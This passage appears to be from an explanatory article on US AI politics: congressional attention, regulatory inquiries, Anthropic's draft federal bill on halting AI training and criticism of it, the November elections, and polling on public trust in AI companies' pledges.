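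Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that when Soares arranged to meet one representative in Washington that autumn, about six came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left. The same post quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

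Regulators have mostly investigated what companies have already done. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed at the end of that month that it was investigating the industry. That inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the September warnings can't have prompted it.

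Trump opposes slowing down AI development. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The accord he signed days later fits that position, because it leaves the companies to police themselves.

Anthropic wants a federal law, but it circulated a draft that would have made it hard for the government to stop an AI company. According to Wiblin, a podcast host who criticizes the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training. The secretary would have to persuade a single federal court that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on advanced AI.

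Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has good reason not to give a hostile administration wide powers over the company, but he thinks it should then leave the power to halt AI with the states. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, though Wiblin saw no sign that it would let states halt training. The dispute also affects how people will judge Anthropic's other promises, because those who think it is gambling with their lives will want someone outside the company to have the power to stop it, and an evaluator can only report the risk.

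The November elections made new laws somewhat more likely. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the broadest state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election, voiced the moral complaint: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, so opponents of regulation need far fewer allies than its supporters do.

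### Whether the pledges have restored any trust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A single poll from around the time of the pledges can't show whether the pledges affected that trust. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but they were judging the technology, not the companies.

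Gallup's yearly question about trust in businesses' use of AI should eventually allow a comparison, but by then the elections and California's lawsuit will also have affected the answers. Most people will also never read an agreement about who may talk to which employee, and those who follow the details were disappointed by OpenAI's terms. If Amodei is right that the public always suspects a trick, a company that promises employee-like access and then delivers less could lose more trust than one that promised nothing.
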